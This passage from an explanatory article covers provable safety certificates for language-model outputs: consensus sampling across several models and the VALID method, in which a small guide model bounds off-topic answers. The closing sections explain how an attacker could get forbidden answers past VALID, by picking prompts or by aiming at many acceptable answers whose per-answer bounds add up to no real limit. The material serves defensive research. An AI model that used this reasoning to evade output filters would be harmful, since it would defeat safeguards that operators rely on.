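With the three models of the cook and s = R = 1, the procedure uses beans 50% of the time and rice 30%, and gives no answer 20% of the time, just like the pessimistic imitator. With R = 5, it fails to answer only about 0.03% of the time. But raising R weakens the guarantee, because the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define what "unsafe" means.

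A small experiment used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. In 30 attempts, the consensus procedure never returned one. It gave no answer in 37% of cases when limited to one round, but always gave an answer when allowed four rounds. This was an easy test, because the other two sources were the same model and agreed perfectly.

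Separately trained language models may agree much less. Even two safe ones can assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and the procedure would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers. The method also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, which is a serious concern if they all learned from the same data.

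A December 2025 reply, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, changes the procedure so that it always returns a response after a limited number of rejections. This makes it more useful for a chatbot but removes the option of stopping, which a cautious burrito machine would need most.

### A small guide for a large model

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a single learned model of good text and proves a limit relative to that model. Its method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow task, such as answering medical questions. A large general model L writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, checks them.

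Given a prompt x, L writes an answer y that is N tokens long. VALID accepts the answer if

log₂ (L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

so k is a limit in bits per token. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, and if every attempt fails the system declines to answer. The method adapts the filter that Vyas and colleagues designed for copyright.

For every possible prompt, the probability that the system gives the answer y is at most

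2^(kN) · T · G(y).

VALID can accept y only if L gave it a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and VALID samples from L at most T times. The probability that VALID outputs y is therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). The guide G is not given the prompt, so nothing the user writes can change this limit.

For an answer of ten tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1, the factor 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. If it gives each token 0.01, the limit is about 1 in 100 trillion.

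To get the forbidden answer past VALID, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes L unlikely to give it. Suppose a prompt makes L write the second answer with an average probability of 0.1 per token. That is ten times the guide's figure, a difference of 3.3 bits per token, so VALID rejects the answer. VALID can accept it only if L's average is at most 0.04 per token.

Few guarantees cover every prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for instance, certifies an AI judge that looks for attacks, but only for prompts from the same source as its test data. Its guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the judge.

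### How well VALID works

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on three subjects. For Shakespeare's plays and computer-science news, L was a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the guides had 34 million and 109 million parameters. For medical questions, L was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. The off-topic texts included film reviews and the Bible for the first two subjects, and general-knowledge questions for the third.

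The researchers set k so that VALID refused 10% of the good answers. On all three subjects, the limit was then below 1 in 10 billion for 95% of the off-topic answers. For the typical off-topic medical answer, the limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than Llama's own probability of giving that answer.

An operator might instead start by choosing a worst-case limit. To keep the probability of every off-topic answer in the medical test set below 1 in 100,000, VALID had to refuse about 15% of the good answers. Allowing up to five attempts roughly halved refusals in many settings, while raising the limit only fivefold.

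Those figures are for answers from existing datasets. VALID did worse on answers that Llama wrote. The appendix implies that if VALID refused 10% of the good answers, at least a tenth of Llama's off-topic answers would still pass. To get that share below a tenth, VALID had to refuse somewhere between 10% and 20% of the good answers.

Emde and colleagues also measured how much useful knowledge was left, counting a question only if Llama got it right and VALID accepted the correct answer. The table gives the scores on two medical question sets at different worst-case limits.

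| Limit for any off-topic test answer | PubMedQA | Medical part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No VALID | 73.4% | not given |
| 1 (no real limit) | not given | 37.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% | not given |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% | 14.1% |

The guide had learned from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about medical research. MMLU consists of exam questions, which are worded differently, and the guide often treated them as off-topic. Taylor expected false rejections of this kind.

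Using the guide alone would be safer, but small models are much less capable. In a toy task of sorting and rearranging characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the general model.

### What the certificate leaves out

VALID limits the probability of each answer separately, so the limits on many answers can add up to a high probability. Suppose an attacker wants a ten-token answer and would accept any of 25 tokens in each position, which makes about 95 trillion acceptable answers. If the guide gives every token a probability of 0.01 and k is 2, each answer has a limit of about 1 in 95 trillion. These limits add up to 1, so the certificate doesn't limit the attacker's chance of getting one of the answers.

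Emde and colleagues consider a chatbot that handles ten requests a second, whose operator can tolerate one off-topic answer a year, and suggest a limit of about one in a billion per request. That limit is right for a single forbidden answer, but if there are a thousand, each with the same limit, the chatbot could give around 300 of them a year.

Calculating the sum is impractical because nobody can list all the forbidden answers. Consensus sampling limits the total, but only relative to the safest models in the group, whose risk may be unknown. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses samples to find rigorous upper and lower limits on the total probability of harmful output for a given prompt. Finding the exact total is impractical because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length.

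The certificate can also become weaker as answers get longer. Each extra token multiplies the limit by 2^k times the probability that the guide gives that token. If that probability is 0.05 and k = 2, the factor is 0.2, so longer answers have lower limits. With k = 5, the factor is 1.6, and the limit soon exceeds 1 and becomes meaningless. In the medical test, the value of k that best separated good answers from off-topic ones was 5.35. By the formula, the limit then shrinks with length only if the guide's average probability per token is below about 0.025.

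VALID keeps the system close to G, which is only a learned stand-in for good text. If G is small, it may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so a chatbot could stay on the subject of medicine and still give dangerous advice. G also scores answers without their questions. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year", which is fine if the user asked how often a tax report is due but not if they asked how often to shower.

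The tests on computer-science news produced a small example of the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. Some of the sequences to which both the guide and the large model gave the highest probabilities were meaningless repetitions, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over. Emde and colleagues considered these harmless and left out the most extreme 0.01% of cases when reporting maximum probabilities for this subject. The repetitions still show that a guide trained only on good examples can give a high probability to simple text that no sensible writer would produce.
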